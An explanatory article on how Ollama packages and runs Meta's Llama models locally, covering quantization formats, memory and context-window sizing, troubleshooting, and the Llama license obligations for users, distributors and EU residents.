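# Ollama's role in distributing Meta's Llama models to local users

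## What Ollama is and how it runs a Llama model

Ollama is a free, open-source program that downloads a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) and runs it on the user's own computer. Jeffrey Morgan and Michael Chiang released the first version in July 2023, and it now works on macOS, Windows and Linux. A user types one command, such as `ollama run llama3.1`, and a chat opens in the terminal, the window for typed commands. Llama 3.1 is part of Meta's Llama family of language models.

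### Llama and open weights

A language model consists mostly of weights, usually billions of numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights file, suitable software and enough memory can run the model. Many AI companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to the models. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whether or not its license counts as open source.

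Llama became open in this sense only gradually. Meta announced the first version in February 2023 and gave the weights, for non-commercial use, to researchers whose applications it approved case by case. A week later somebody put a copy on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Llama 2 followed on July 18, 2023, on broader terms that allowed many commercial uses. Meta kept releasing new versions until April 2025, when it released Llama 4, still the latest, so any Llama model installed today is at least twenty months old. In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama in its own chatbots with a model called Muse Spark.

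### From published weights to a working laptop

When Meta released Llama 2 in mid-2023, it was still hard for most people to run on their own computers. Users had to apply for access through a form and wait. The files were large. Even the smallest version has about 7 billion weights, which take up roughly 14 GB at two bytes each. Meta had also written its Python code for machines with a powerful graphics processor (GPU), which most laptops lack.

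Georgi Gerganov's program llama.cpp, first released in March 2023, had already dealt with much of the hardware problem. It implemented Llama's calculations in plain C and C++, so they could run on an ordinary processor without any other software underneath. It also relied heavily on quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits. This reduces the memory the model needs but makes it somewhat less accurate. In August 2023 the project introduced GGUF, a file format that holds a model's weights and the information a program needs to load them, such as the model's vocabulary. In *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) calls GGUF an industry standard and says llama.cpp is at the core of almost every tool for running models locally, including Ollama.

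But llama.cpp was an engine for running models, and it left much of the setup to the user. Murtuza describes it as source code that users are supposed to compile (ready-made versions also exist), with no standard place on disk for the program or its models, and says it should sit behind a friendlier front end. Ollama supplied one, with an installer, a catalog of models already converted and compressed, sensible settings for each model, and a way for other programs to use them. It still relied on llama.cpp for the hard numerical work, and people later disputed how much credit it gave the project.

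### The founders and the Docker pattern

Morgan and Chiang had done something similar before. Docker packs a program and everything it needs into a single "image", which developers download from a catalog, Docker Hub, and run with a short command. In its early years, Docker was awkward to set up on a Mac. Morgan and Chiang built Kitematic, a Mac application that handled the setup, with Sean Li, whom they had met as students at the University of Waterloo in Canada. When Docker bought it in March 2015, a Docker manager said the time needed to get started had fallen from between 30 minutes and an hour to three minutes, according to The Register's *Docker snacks on Mac app chaps* (2015). The figures are rough, since they come from the buyer, but the product was plainly meant to remove steps. Docker's announcement describes automatic installation, a search bar for finding any public image, and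 a screen of chosen images that users could "run instantly".

Kitematic's makers joined Docker, where their work became Docker Desktop, launched in 2016. Ollama (2026), a post signed by both founders, connects that work to language models. They write that powerful open models were free to download, "but it was hard to get them working", and that developers wanted to use them as easily as the commercial models available over the internet.

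Docker's image specification inspired Ollama's model format, according to the project's introductory page from two days after Llama 2 came out (Ollama, 2023). Ollama also takes much of its vocabulary from Docker. Users *pull* a model from a *registry*, pick a version by its *tag*, and receive a *manifest* that lists the *layers*.

### July 18, 2023

The software index Ecosyste.ms dates Ollama's code repository to June 26, 2023, and the first numbered version came out on July 8. Meta published Llama 2 ten days later, and Ollama could run it the same day. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, reported in *Ollama* (2023) that users could download the model directly from Ollama's own registry, without an account or a waiting list.

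This was possible because Ollama hosted its own copies of the weights, which Meta's new license allowed under certain conditions. Ollama's users therefore did not have to fill out Meta's form. The downloads were also much smaller than Meta's originals because Ollama offered quantized versions, at 3.8 GB for the model with 7 billion weights and 7.3 GB for the one with 13 billion. These were two of the six entries in the catalog. The program was still an "early preview" and ran only on Macs with Apple's own chips.

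Ollama was simpler to set up than the method in *Run Llama 2 on your own Mac using LLM and Homebrew* (Willison, 2023), published two weeks later. That method began by installing a command-line tool through Homebrew, a package manager for the Mac, and then adding a plugin that connected the tool to llama.cpp. Willison warned that the Python supplied with macOS might not work properly. These steps would not have delayed a programmer for long, but Ollama's one installer and one command made a real difference for somebody who had never used a package manager.

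### What happens after `ollama run llama3.1`

Ollama consists of a background server that runs the model and a small client, the `ollama` terminal command, that sends it requests. Ollama's *api* (2025), a reference page for programmers, notes that this client uses the same interface as any other program that communicates with the server.

Ollama first works out which model the user means. It completes a short name such as `llama3.1` with defaults that its code documentation lists: the company's own registry, the `library` section of that registry, and the tag `latest`. The full name is then `library/llama3.1:latest`. Despite its name, `latest` is only the default tag. Here it selects the smallest of the three Llama 3.1 models, which has 8 billion weights and is a 4.9 GB download according to Ollama Explorer, an unofficial catalog. To get a larger one, the user specifies its tag, as in `llama3.1:70b`.

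If the model is not yet on the disk, Ollama requests its manifest from the registry. Ollama's *manifest* (2025) defines this as a list of the model's layers, or parts, with the type, size in bytes and digest of each. Ollama computes the digest from the layer's contents, so changing even one byte gives a different result. The program uses the digest to check that a download has arrived intact and to name the layer's file. An early version of Ollama's *FAQ* describes one folder for the manifests, with a small file for each tag, and another, `blobs`, for the layers.

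Ollama then downloads whatever parts are missing. The catalog page for an earlier model, Ollama's *llama3:8b*, shows what a Llama package contains:

| Part | Contents in `llama3:8b` | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8.03 billion quantized numbers, nearly all of the 4.7 GB | The model itself |
| Chat template | A short text pattern with slots for instructions and messages | Puts a conversation into the form Meta used in training |
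| Default settings | Mainly the markers at which Ollama stops the output | Ends each answer in the right place |
| License | Meta's Llama 3 license of April 18, 2024 | Gives the user the terms along with the model |

The template matters because Meta trained the chat versions of Llama on conversations with special markers, for instance to open and close each speaker's turn. Ollama has to put the same markers around whatever the user types. If the template is wrong, the model receives text in an unfamiliar pattern, and its answers may get worse or run on past their natural end. The forum thread *Ollama model registry provides wrong chat template* contains a complaint about the template for a Google model, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face serves in Ollama's format. That package contains 9.7 GB of weights and a 159-byte template.

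Keeping the parts separate also lets users customize a model without storing a second copy of its weights. The user writes a short text file, called a Modelfile, that names a base model and changes some of its settings. The example in Ollama's 2023 introduction starts from Llama 2, sets the temperature (how random the model's word choices are) and adds a standing instruction to answer as Mario, the video-game character. The new model has its own name and runs like any other, but its manifest points to the weights file already on the disk.

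Next the server loads the weights into memory. According to Ollama's current *FAQ*, the server compares the memory the model needs with what is free on the computer's GPUs. If the model fits on one GPU, the server loads it there, which usually gives the best speed. Otherwise it spreads the model across all available GPUs. If the GPUs don't have enough free memory, part or all of the model goes into the computer's ordinary memory. The command `ollama ps` shows how much of the model is in each kind of memory. The model stays loaded for five minutes after its last use, so a second question in that time doesn't have to wait for it to reload.

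To answer a message, Ollama first inserts it into the template. If the conversation is too long for the model to process at once, Ollama leaves out some of it. The engine splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the weights to calculate which tokens are likely to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it reaches a stop marker. The words appear in the terminal as the engine produces them.

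Programs other than the terminal can also use Llama through Ollama. Ollama's server listens on port 11434, a numbered channel through which programs on a computer exchange data, and any program on the machine can send it the name of a model and a prompt. This lets a note-taking application or a code editor use Llama without its own code for running language models. Ollama's catalog page *Meta Llama 3.1* now gives ready-made commands for starting coding assistants, such as Claude Code and Codex, with the model. By default, the server accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Its owner can change this with one setting. Some have done so carelessly, and security researchers have found many Ollama servers open to the public internet.

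### What stays on the machine

Once downloaded, a Llama model runs locally without an internet connection. Prompts and answers stay on the computer, and Ollama states in its FAQ that it does not see them. Its *Privacy Policy* does allow it to collect limited technical data, such as the program's version and the number of requests. This promise is slightly weaker than the one in its early FAQ, where Ollama said it collected no data about how people used a model.

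Running Llama locally keeps a conversation away from a cloud company, but someone who gets hold of the computer may still be able to read it. Murtuza installed Ollama, llama.cpp and a similar program, LM Studio, on clean Windows and Linux systems, then searched the disks and memory as a police investigator might. The search turned up records of which models had run and plain-text prompt histories.

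Ollama now also offers hosted models, which run on the company's own servers, for people whose computers are too small to run them. It was previewing these models in September 2025. Ollama's *Cloud* (2025) lists the first four, which came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen and included no Llama model. The company has since turned this into a paid service that requires an account.

Hosted and local models are easy to confuse because both answer through the same commands and the same local port. In the examples in Ollama's *Cloud models*, the hosted models have names ending in `-cloud`. Prompts to a hosted model go to Ollama's servers, although the company says that it neither stores them nor trains on them. Users who want to prevent this can set `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD` to 1 and restart the program, which turns off hosted models and web search but leaves local models working.

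## Choosing a Llama variant that fits the computer

Quantization shrinks Llama 3.1 8B from 16 GB, in the 16-bit form that Meta published, to the 4.9 GB that `ollama run llama3.1` downloads. Users can choose another format by specifying its tag. The format affects how much memory remains for the conversation, how fast the text appears and, to a smaller degree, how good the text is.

### How quantization works

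Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so a 4-bit format stores each weight as a nearby value from a set of 16 evenly spaced ones. The spacing has to suit the size of the weights, which varies across the model, so llama.cpp divides the weights into small blocks and gives each block its own spacing, or scale.

Q4_0 is the simplest of llama.cpp's 4-bit formats. It stores weights in blocks of 32, with one scale per block and a whole number from −8 to 7 for each weight (Kurt, 2026, *Which Quantization Should I Use?*). The program multiplies the whole number by the scale to recover an approximate weight.

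The table shows the calculation for seven weights from a made-up block. The largest in absolute value is −0.080, so the scale is 0.080 ÷ 8 = 0.010.

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Recovered weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.080 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.080 | 0 |
| 0.078 | 7.8 | 7 | 0.070 | 0.008 |
| 0.052 | 5.2 | 5 | 0.050 | 0.002 |
| 0.031 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.030 | 0.001 |
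| −0.024 | −2.4 | −2 | −0.020 | 0.004 |
| 0.007 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| −0.003 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |

Rounding normally changes a weight by at most half the scale, which is 0.005 here. The second weight changes by more because it would round to 8, but the largest number that can be stored is 7. A single large weight causes much larger errors. If another weight in the block were −0.8, the scale would be 0.1, and the seven weights above would be restored as −0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and four zeros. Small blocks limit these errors to a few weights, but they need more scales.

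An early version of the format calculated each block's scale by dividing the largest weight by 7, and stored the scale in 32 bits. In a discussion on GitHub (2023), a contributor proposed a 16-bit scale and dividing by 8 instead, with a change of sign where the largest weight is positive, so that the block uses the whole range from −8 to 7. The format now uses both changes, so a block of 32 weights takes 32 × 4 + 16 = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight.

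### Why Q4_K_M replaced Q4_0

Q4_K_M belongs to a newer family, the K-quants. It mainly uses Q4_K, which groups eight blocks of 32 weights into a super-block of 256. Each block has an offset as well as a scale. The formula in llama.cpp's source code is weight = a × q + b, where a is the scale, q is the stored number and b is the offset. If a block's weights run from −0.02 to 0.08, the offset lets all 16 values fall in that range, whereas Q4_0 would use nearly half of them for negative numbers that rarely occur.

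The offsets take no extra space overall, because Q4_K stores scales and offsets in 6 bits each and adds two 16-bit numbers per super-block to convert them. The total is 256 × 4 + 8 × 12 + 32 = 1,152 bits, which is again 4.5 bits per weight.

The "M" in Q4_K_M stands for medium and refers to a mixture of formats. According to datatab, who publishes quantized models on Hugging Face, the mixture usually uses the 6-bit format Q6_K for half of the matrices of two sensitive types and Q4_K for the rest. For Llama 3.1 8B, this averages 4.89 bits per weight, according to *quantize*, llama.cpp's manual for the conversion tool.

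The extra bits in Q4_K_M make the model's predictions noticeably better than with Q4_0. llama.cpp's developers judge formats mainly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of a real text. A perplexity of 6 corresponds to the uncertainty of an even choice among six tokens. llama.cpp's *Perplexity* lists a score of about 6.23 for the unquantized Llama 3 8B on a set of Wikipedia articles. Q4_0 raises that score by 0.47 and Q4_K_M by 0.18, so Q4_K_M avoids more than 60% of the increase with a file about 6% larger. The advantage also holds for large models. In *Quantization improvements for k_quants*, Kawrakow (2023) measured an increase of 3.6% for Q4_0 and 1.2% for Q4_K_M on Llama 2 70B. Earlier in the same discussion, TheBloke, who converted models for others to download, had already decided to stop offering Q4_0.

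That was in August 2023, and Ollama took longer to change. Its default for Llama 3, released in April 2024, is Q4_0 in both sizes. The release notes for Ollama's *v0.1.35*, from May 2024, also use Q4_0 in their example of quantizing a model. By April 2025 the default had changed for at least one other family. A test in AkitaOnRails' *Testing LLMs with Aider on RunPod* (2025) shows Q4_K_M as the default for Qwen 2.5 Coder, a Chinese programming model.

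Ollama's default format for Llama appears to have changed from Q4_0 to Q4_K_M between versions 3 and 3.1. A user-uploaded model in Ollama's catalog, *llama3.1-8b*, comes in many formats, including Q4_0 at 4.7 GB and Q4_K_M at 4.9 GB. The official default for Llama 3.1 is also 4.9 GB. The exact date of the change is uncertain because Ollama can replace the file behind a tag, so the current file may be newer than the July 2024 release. The command `ollama run llama3` still uses the old default.

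### From bits to gigabytes

A model file's size in bytes is roughly the number of weights times the bits per weight, divided by eight. Llama 3 8B has 8.03 billion weights and Llama 3 70B has 70.6 billion. The 3.1 versions are the same size.

| Format | Bits per weight | 8B, calculated | 8B, listed | 70B, calculated | 70B, listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 16.1 GB | – | 141.2 GB | – |
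| Q8_0 | 8.5 | 8.5 GB | 8.5 GB | 75.0 GB | 75 GB |
| Q4_K_M | 4.89 | 4.9 GB | 4.9 GB | 43.2 GB | 43 GB |
| Q4_0 | 4.5 | 4.5 GB | 4.7 GB | 39.7 GB | 40 GB |

Q8_0 works like Q4_0 but with 8-bit numbers, which is why it takes 8.5 bits. The listed sizes come from Ollama's catalog entries for *llama3:8b-text-q8_0*, *llama3:70b-instruct-q8_0*, *llama3:70b* and the smaller Llama 3, and from Ollama Explorer for Q4_K_M.

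Only the Q4_0 files are larger than the formula predicts, because llama.cpp uses more bits per weight for the matrix at the end of the model, which scores every token in the vocabulary. According to Kawrakow, it normally keeps this matrix in Q6_K even when the rest of the model has 4-bit weights. In the 8B model, the matrix has 128,256 rows, one per token, and 4,096 columns, or 525 million weights. Storing them at about 6.56 bits each instead of 4.5 adds 0.14 GB and brings the file to 4.65 GB, which rounds to the listed 4.7. The matrix in the 70B model is twice as wide and adds 0.27 GB, for a total of 40.0 GB.

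### Memory for the conversation

Besides the model's weights, the computer's memory has to hold numbers called keys and values. The model calculates a set of these for each token it processes and uses them again for every later token. Ollama stores them so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. It reserves the space when it loads the model, so a large context window takes up memory even if the conversation is short.

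A formula published on DEV Community, a site for programmers' articles, gives the memory a conversation needs. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads (parallel parts of the attention calculation). For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. One token therefore needs 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 = 65,536 numbers, or 128 KiB at two bytes per number. A context window of 8,192 tokens takes 1 GiB, and the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens takes 16 GiB (a GiB is about 7% more than a GB). A conversation that fills the maximum window needs more than three times as much memory as the model's 4-bit weights.

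The 70B model has 80 layers, and the other dimensions used in this calculation are the same, so it needs 320 KiB per token. That comes to 2.5 GiB for 8,192 tokens and 40 GiB for the maximum of 131,072 tokens.

Ollama can quantize these numbers too. According to Ollama's FAQ, an 8-bit cache takes about half the memory, usually with no noticeable effect on quality. A 4-bit cache takes about a quarter, with a quality loss that may be noticeable in long contexts. The user sets `OLLAMA_KV_CACHE_TYPE` to `q8_0` or `q4_0` and turns on Flash Attention, a more efficient way to compute attention. The setting applies to every model on the machine.

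### What 4-bit storage costs in accuracy

Perplexity is a sensitive measure, but users can't tell from it how many more questions the model will get wrong. To test this directly, Kurt used llama.cpp's own tool to convert one 16-bit file of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version, to 13 formats, then ran the same five tests on each: school math problems (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU), following precise instructions (IFEval), choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) and avoiding popular falsehoods (TruthfulQA).

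| Format | File size | Math | Knowledge | Instructions | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16.1 GB | 77.63 | 63.50 | 78.93 | 69.47 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 GB | 77.48 | 63.43 | 78.79 | 69.41 |
| Q5_0 | 5.6 GB | 79.08 | 63.18 | 80.14 | 69.92 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 GB | 77.41 | 62.43 | 79.06 | 69.15 |
| Q4_0 | 4.7 GB | 75.66 | 62.20 | 77.46 | 67.98 |
| Q3_K_S | 3.7 GB | 68.31 | 59.31 | 73.89 | 65.49 |

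Q4_K_M lost 0.3 points on average, which could be chance, since the standard errors Kurt reports for the separate tests imply an uncertainty of roughly half a point on each average. Its one probable loss is in general knowledge, where it dropped a full point on a test with a standard error of about 0.4. The apparent gain from Q5_0 could also be chance, and Kurt treats it with caution too. Q4_0's loss of 1.5 points is harder to attribute to chance, and the smallest 3-bit format clearly damaged the model, above all in math.

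Kurt recommends the slightly smaller Q4_K_S over Q4_K_M because it averaged 69.17, but a difference of 0.02 points is too small to support that preference. Perplexity is more sensitive to small differences, and Q4_K_M did better on that measure in llama.cpp's tests of Llama 3 8B, where perplexity rose by 0.18 with Q4_K_M and 0.27 with Q4_K_S.

Quantization can also change how a model formats its answers. Kurt's math scores above count the right number wherever it appears in the answer. When the final answer also had to follow a set format, the 16-bit model scored 24.6, Q4_K_M 14.5 and Q5_0 37.7. These scores don't fall steadily as the number of bits decreases, but anyone whose software has to parse Llama's answers should test the exact variant they plan to use. Kurt also did not test long documents, and the results may not carry over to models of other sizes.

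Smaller files also generate text faster. The processor has to read the weights from memory for every token it produces, and on most home computers this takes longer than the arithmetic. In llama.cpp's manual, Llama 3.1 8B is measured at 29 tokens per second at 16 bits, 51 at Q8_0 and 72 at Q4_K_M. The time to process a prompt did not improve, because arithmetic is the bottleneck at that stage.

### Choices for 8, 16 and 64 GB

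The standard Llama 3.1 8B barely fits on a computer with 8 GB of memory. The weights and a 4,096-token context window need about 5.4 GB, and the operating system and a browser can easily use the rest. Llama 3.2 3B, which takes about 2 GB and starts with `ollama run llama3.2`, is the safer choice if other programs have to stay open. A separate graphics card with 8 GB of memory has more room for the 8B model because it holds little else.

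With 16 GB of memory, a computer can run the standard 8B download with a context window of 32,768 tokens, using about 9 GB in total. A user could instead use the memory for a higher-precision format. Ollama's `llama3.1:8b-text-q6_K` is 6.6 GB, but "text" in a tag marks the base model, which continues text and isn't trained for chat. The chat version is `llama3.1:8b-instruct-q6_K`. In Kurt's tests, Q6_K averaged 69.23, hardly more than Q4_K_M, so the longer window is the better use of the memory for most purposes.

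A 64 GB machine can run the 70B model, which improves quality far more than any change of format would. At Q4_K_M the model takes 43 GB, and a context of 8,192 tokens adds 2.7 GB. Willison reported running a 70B model on a Mac with 64 GB. Macs with Apple's chips are well suited to a model this size because the GPU shares the main memory. On a PC with 64 GB of ordinary memory and a small graphics card, the processor has to do most of the computation, so answers come slowly. The 75 GB Q8_0 version doesn't fit in 64 GB, and neither does the standard download of the smallest Llama 4 model.

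Ollama Explorer suggests at least 6.1 GB of memory for the 8B model and 53.8 GB for the 70B. These figures are the file size plus 25%, so they don't include memory for the context window, which often determines whether a model fits.

### When a run goes wrong

The most common problem is a context window far shorter than the advertised one. Ollama's catalog page for Llama 3.1 lists 128K tokens, but Ollama sets the default according to the computer's graphics memory. Its *Context length* page gives the defaults as 4k tokens below 24 GiB, 32k from 24 to 48 GiB, and 256k at 48 GiB or more. Most laptops therefore get 4k, about 3,000 English words. Ollama's FAQ still lists 4,096 for all computers, and Los Techies' *The Config That Changed Everything* (2026) lists 2,048, which was the default until Ollama doubled it in version 0.6.7.

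A context window that is too short often produces no error message. Instead, the model ignores an instruction from early in the conversation or summarizes only part of a long document. The blogger Zehner describes coding agents (programs in which a model works through a task in many steps) that lose track of their work and fail to use their tools properly. The Autodidacts' *How to increase Ollama context length* reports that a model for reading scanned text returned nothing at the default of 4,096 tokens.

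The command `ollama ps` shows the size of the context window in its CONTEXT column. The user can enlarge the window by moving a slider in the Ollama app, typing `/set parameter num_ctx 32768` during a chat, or starting the server with `OLLAMA_CONTEXT_LENGTH=32768 ollama serve`. The Autodidacts found that this last setting had no effect, so users should run `ollama ps` again to check it. Stanford Sherlock, the guide to a computing cluster at Stanford University, recommends a Modelfile with the line `PARAMETER num_ctx 65536`, which saves the setting under a new model name.

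A larger context window can require more memory than the GPU has. Ollama advises at least 64,000 tokens for coding and agents, which take 7.8 GiB on top of the weights with Llama 3.1 8B. Hardware Corner's *What Is Context Length in LLMs and How It Impacts Your VRAM* explains that whatever no longer fits on the GPU spills into ordinary memory, which is much slower. Ollama's automatic default can also cause spill on a large machine. With 48 GiB of graphics memory, the 70B model fits with a short window, but Llama's full 128K would need about 40 GiB more, so the user should set a shorter window.

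When part of a model spills out of GPU memory, text appears very slowly. Los Techies tried a 17 GB Qwen model on a 16 GB card and got nothing useful within 300 seconds, partly because the model wrote a long chain of reasoning first. The PROCESSOR column of `ollama ps` shows "100% GPU" when the whole model is on the GPU, while an entry such as "48%/52% CPU/GPU" means that part of it is in ordinary memory. A shorter context window, an 8-bit cache or a smaller model can keep everything on the GPU.

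A faulty chat template affects the model's output but not its speed. Typical signs are stray markers in the text, an answer that runs on into an invented user question, or incoherence. The risk is greatest with files from outside Ollama's official packages. A base model chosen by mistake behaves in much the same way because it was not trained to take turns in a conversation.

point.free's *Open weights are not open source* complains that users can't trace such failures, because Ollama chooses the format, context and other settings without telling them. It is true that a beginner sees none of these choices. But they are not hard to find: `ollama show llama3.1` prints the quantization format and the model's maximum context, and adding `--template` prints the template. If an imported Llama file gives strange answers and the official package of the same model doesn't, the template is the first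 thing to compare.

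## What Meta's license requires when Llama comes through Ollama

Two licenses apply when someone runs Llama through Ollama. Ollama itself is under the MIT License, according to AMD's *Licensing information*, which lists the software in one of AMD's packages. The MIT License lets anyone use, change or sell the program as long as copies keep the copyright notice. It doesn't cover the Llama weights that Ollama downloads. Meta claims ownership of the weights and sets their terms in the Llama Community License.

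### How the terms changed from Llama 2 to Llama 4

Meta wrote a new license for each release, and a model stays under the one it came with. `ollama run llama3` and `ollama run llama3.1` therefore start models with different terms. The basic permission has stayed the same. In Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), as in the earlier versions, people may use, copy, modify and distribute the weights worldwide without paying. The conditions have changed more:

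| Term | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 3 (April 2024) | Llama 3.1 (July 2024) | Llama 3.2 to 4 (from September 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Distributors must pass on the license and a notice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Required label | None | "Built with Meta Llama 3" | "Built with Llama" | "Built with Llama" |
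| Name of a derived model must begin with | No rule | "Llama 3" | "Llama" | "Llama" |
| Use of outputs to improve other language models | Only Llama 2 and its derivatives | Only Llama 3 and its derivatives | Allowed, with the naming rule | Allowed, with the naming rule |
| Rights in models that process images, for people and companies based in the EU | No special rule | No special rule | No special rule | Withheld |

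Fortune (2023) described the limit of 700 million users as a move to lock out rivals. The limit applies to a company's user count in the calendar month before a version's release, which for Llama 2 was June 2023. A company that passes the limit later keeps its rights to that version, but the license for the next version sets a new date. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, the count includes users of all products from the company and its affiliates, including hardware customers.

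The rule on outputs matters to developers who want to use one model to write training examples for another. Meta's *LLAMA 2 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* forbids using Llama 2 or its outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta's FAQ describes the ban more broadly, as covering all AI models. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a line-by-line comparison, points out that Meta dropped the ban in July 2024. Developers may now train an unrelated model on text from Llama 3.1, but if they release that model, its name must start with "Llama".

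All versions of the license make Meta's acceptable use policy part of the agreement. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids crime, malware, fraud and military uses, among many others. It also forbids deceiving people by presenting Llama's output as human work. Some of the bans affect ordinary businesses. Meta's FAQ gives the example of an electric company, which may not use Llama to help manage the power grid but may use it for work unrelated to running critical infrastructure.

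Meta tightened the policy with Llama 3.2, adding the European exclusion and a ban on intentionally removing usage restrictions or other safety measures. The Llama 3.1 policy, which Meta reproduces on its Hugging Face page for *Llama-3.1-8B*, contains neither provision.

### How the terms reach the user

According to Meta's instructions for developers, users who want the weights directly from Meta must accept the license on its website and wait for approval before Meta emails them a download link. On Hugging Face, the page for Meta's *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* shows the full license and use policy, and visitors must log in and agree to share their contact details with Meta before downloading the model.

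Ollama has no such step, and the license comes with the model. For Llama 3.2 Vision, it is a 7.7 kB text file in a 7.8 GB package. Anyone can also read it on the model's catalog page or print it with `ollama show --license llama3.2-vision`. Ollama's early manual for Modelfiles used Llama 2 as its example of a model that has to be distributed with its license. People who publish their own packages can add a license with the `LICENSE` instruction, which Ollama's *Modelfile Reference* still lists.

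Ollama has included the use policy less consistently. The packages for Llama 2, Llama 3.2 Vision and Llama 4 Scout contain it as a separate part. The Llama 3 8B package and at least one Llama 3.1 package include the license without the policy, though the license gives the policy's web address.

A user who has never opened any of these files may still be bound by them. Under the Llama licenses, a person agrees by clicking "I Accept" or "by using or distributing any portion or element of the Llama Materials", so running the model is enough. It is uncertain whether a court would enforce the terms against someone who never saw them. But a user would gain little by rejecting the agreement, because it also gives Meta's permission to copy and run the weights.

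### Ollama's own duties

Ollama distributes copies of Llama, so it has its own duties under the license. It clearly meets the main one, providing the license with the weights.

Ollama's compliance with the notice requirement is more doubtful. Distributors must include a text file called "Notice" with one sentence that names the license and Meta's copyright. Meta's FAQ applies this rule to a case much like Ollama's, a developer who runs an online library of downloadable models, some of them Llama 3.2. Ollama's packages for Llama 3.2 Vision and *llama4:scout* list no such file, though Ollama could fix this by adding one of about 100 bytes. The required sentence appears only inside the license, as part of the instruction to include it.

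The text of both catalog pages also lacks the words "Built with Llama". Read literally, the license requires this label from everyone who makes the weights available. But in its FAQ, Meta asks for the label only on products and services that are built on Llama or incorporate it, and doesn't mention the label in the library example. On that reading, Ollama doesn't need the label on a page that only offers the model.

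Meta seems unlikely to object on either point. In its announcement *Llama 3.2* (2024), Meta named Ollama as a way to run Llama Stack, its set of tools for building applications, on a single machine, and thanked the company as a partner.

### A private user

Someone who runs Llama 3.1 on a laptop to draft letters has few obligations. They don't distribute anything, so they need no label or notice. They may use the model for paid work, and they own any changes they make to it. They must still follow the use policy, and they promise to cover Meta's costs if a third party brings a claim over how they used the model. The 700-million-user limit could matter only if they use Llama on behalf of a very large technology company they work for.

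Local users become distributors if they publish a model that contains Llama's weights. For example, a user might give Llama 3.1 a standing instruction to answer as Mario, as in Ollama's example, and upload the result to the catalog as `mario`. That package contains Llama's weights, so the user has to include the license and the notice. The user should probably also choose a name that begins with "Llama". It is debatable whether adding an instruction counts as creating or improving a model, but using such a name is easy.

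### A start-up with Llama in its app

A start-up that ships Llama 3.2 3B inside a note-taking app has to do more:

- include the Llama 3.2 license and the Notice file with the app
- display "Built with Llama" prominently on a website, in the app or in its documentation
- tell users about any known dangers of the system, and neither use Llama for forbidden purposes nor allow others to
- if it fine-tunes the model, begin the new model's name with "Llama" (the app can have any name)
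- if it also ships Ollama's program, keep the MIT notice.

According to Meta's FAQ, the label is prominent enough in the first few sentences of an "about" page, but not in a footnote or on the last page of a four-page article. The 700-million-user limit doesn't apply to the app's customers, because the license exempts anyone who receives Llama as part of a finished product.

The duties are less clear if the app contains no weights and only sends requests to a copy of Llama that the customer has pulled through Ollama. The Llama 3 license required the label on any product that *uses* Llama. Meta changed the word to *contains* in Llama 3.1, which seems to exempt this app. But the FAQ still mentions products "built on" Llama, which could easily describe an app that depends on the model for its main feature, so a cautious start-up would add the label anyway.

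### A user in the European Union

Meta does not grant its usual rights in multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, to people domiciled in the EU or companies with their main place of business there. For individuals, the restriction depends on where they live, so visiting or leaving the EU temporarily doesn't change their rights. The restriction covers only the EU, so it doesn't exclude people who live in Norway or Switzerland.

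For Llama 3.2, the EU restriction covers the 11B and 90B vision models but not the text-only 1B and 3B. Llama 3.3 has the same clause, but its only model is text-only, and a member of Meta's Llama team confirmed that the restriction doesn't affect it in reply to ptrdvn's question, *Is EU use permitted with THIS model?* Both Llama 4 models accept images, so an EU resident has no license from Meta to download and run either one for private use, unless an exception applies.

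There is one exception, for "end users of a product or service" that incorporates a multimodal model. A person in Berlin who types `ollama run llama4` has only a weak argument that it covers them as an end user of Ollama. Ollama's program doesn't contain Llama 4, and the user makes their own copy of the weights, which is what the withheld rights cover. Everyone who runs a model locally needs some program to do it, so if any such program counted, the restriction would barely apply to individuals.

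Meta says that an EU resident who works for a company based elsewhere may use the multimodal models for that company's work, but may use them for "their own individual purposes" only through someone else's product. For example, a person in Berlin may use an American firm's image-captioning app with Llama 3.2 Vision built in, but a German start-up may not build the same app.

Hugging Face enforces Meta's EU restriction on multimodal Llama models when users try to download them. Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* reports that when Llama 3.2 came out, the vision models' pages carried a notice saying Meta had disallowed access from the EU. Ollama's catalog pages for Llama 3.2 Vision and Llama 4 Scout give the download command without such a warning. The restriction appears only near the end of the use policy, so an EU resident can easily miss it. EU residents can avoid the restriction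 by using the text-only models.

### DeepSeek models built on Llama

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It also fine-tuned several smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, on reasoning text that R1 had written. Meta's *LLAMA 3.3 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* requires a fine-tuned model's name to begin with "Llama" if its maker distributes it. DeepSeek named the larger Llama-based model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which includes "Llama" but doesn't begin with it.

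Ollama shortened the name further, so users run the model with `ollama run deepseek-r1:70b` and have to read the catalog page to learn that it is built on Llama. The tag `deepseek-r1:8b` now selects a model built on Alibaba's Qwen instead.

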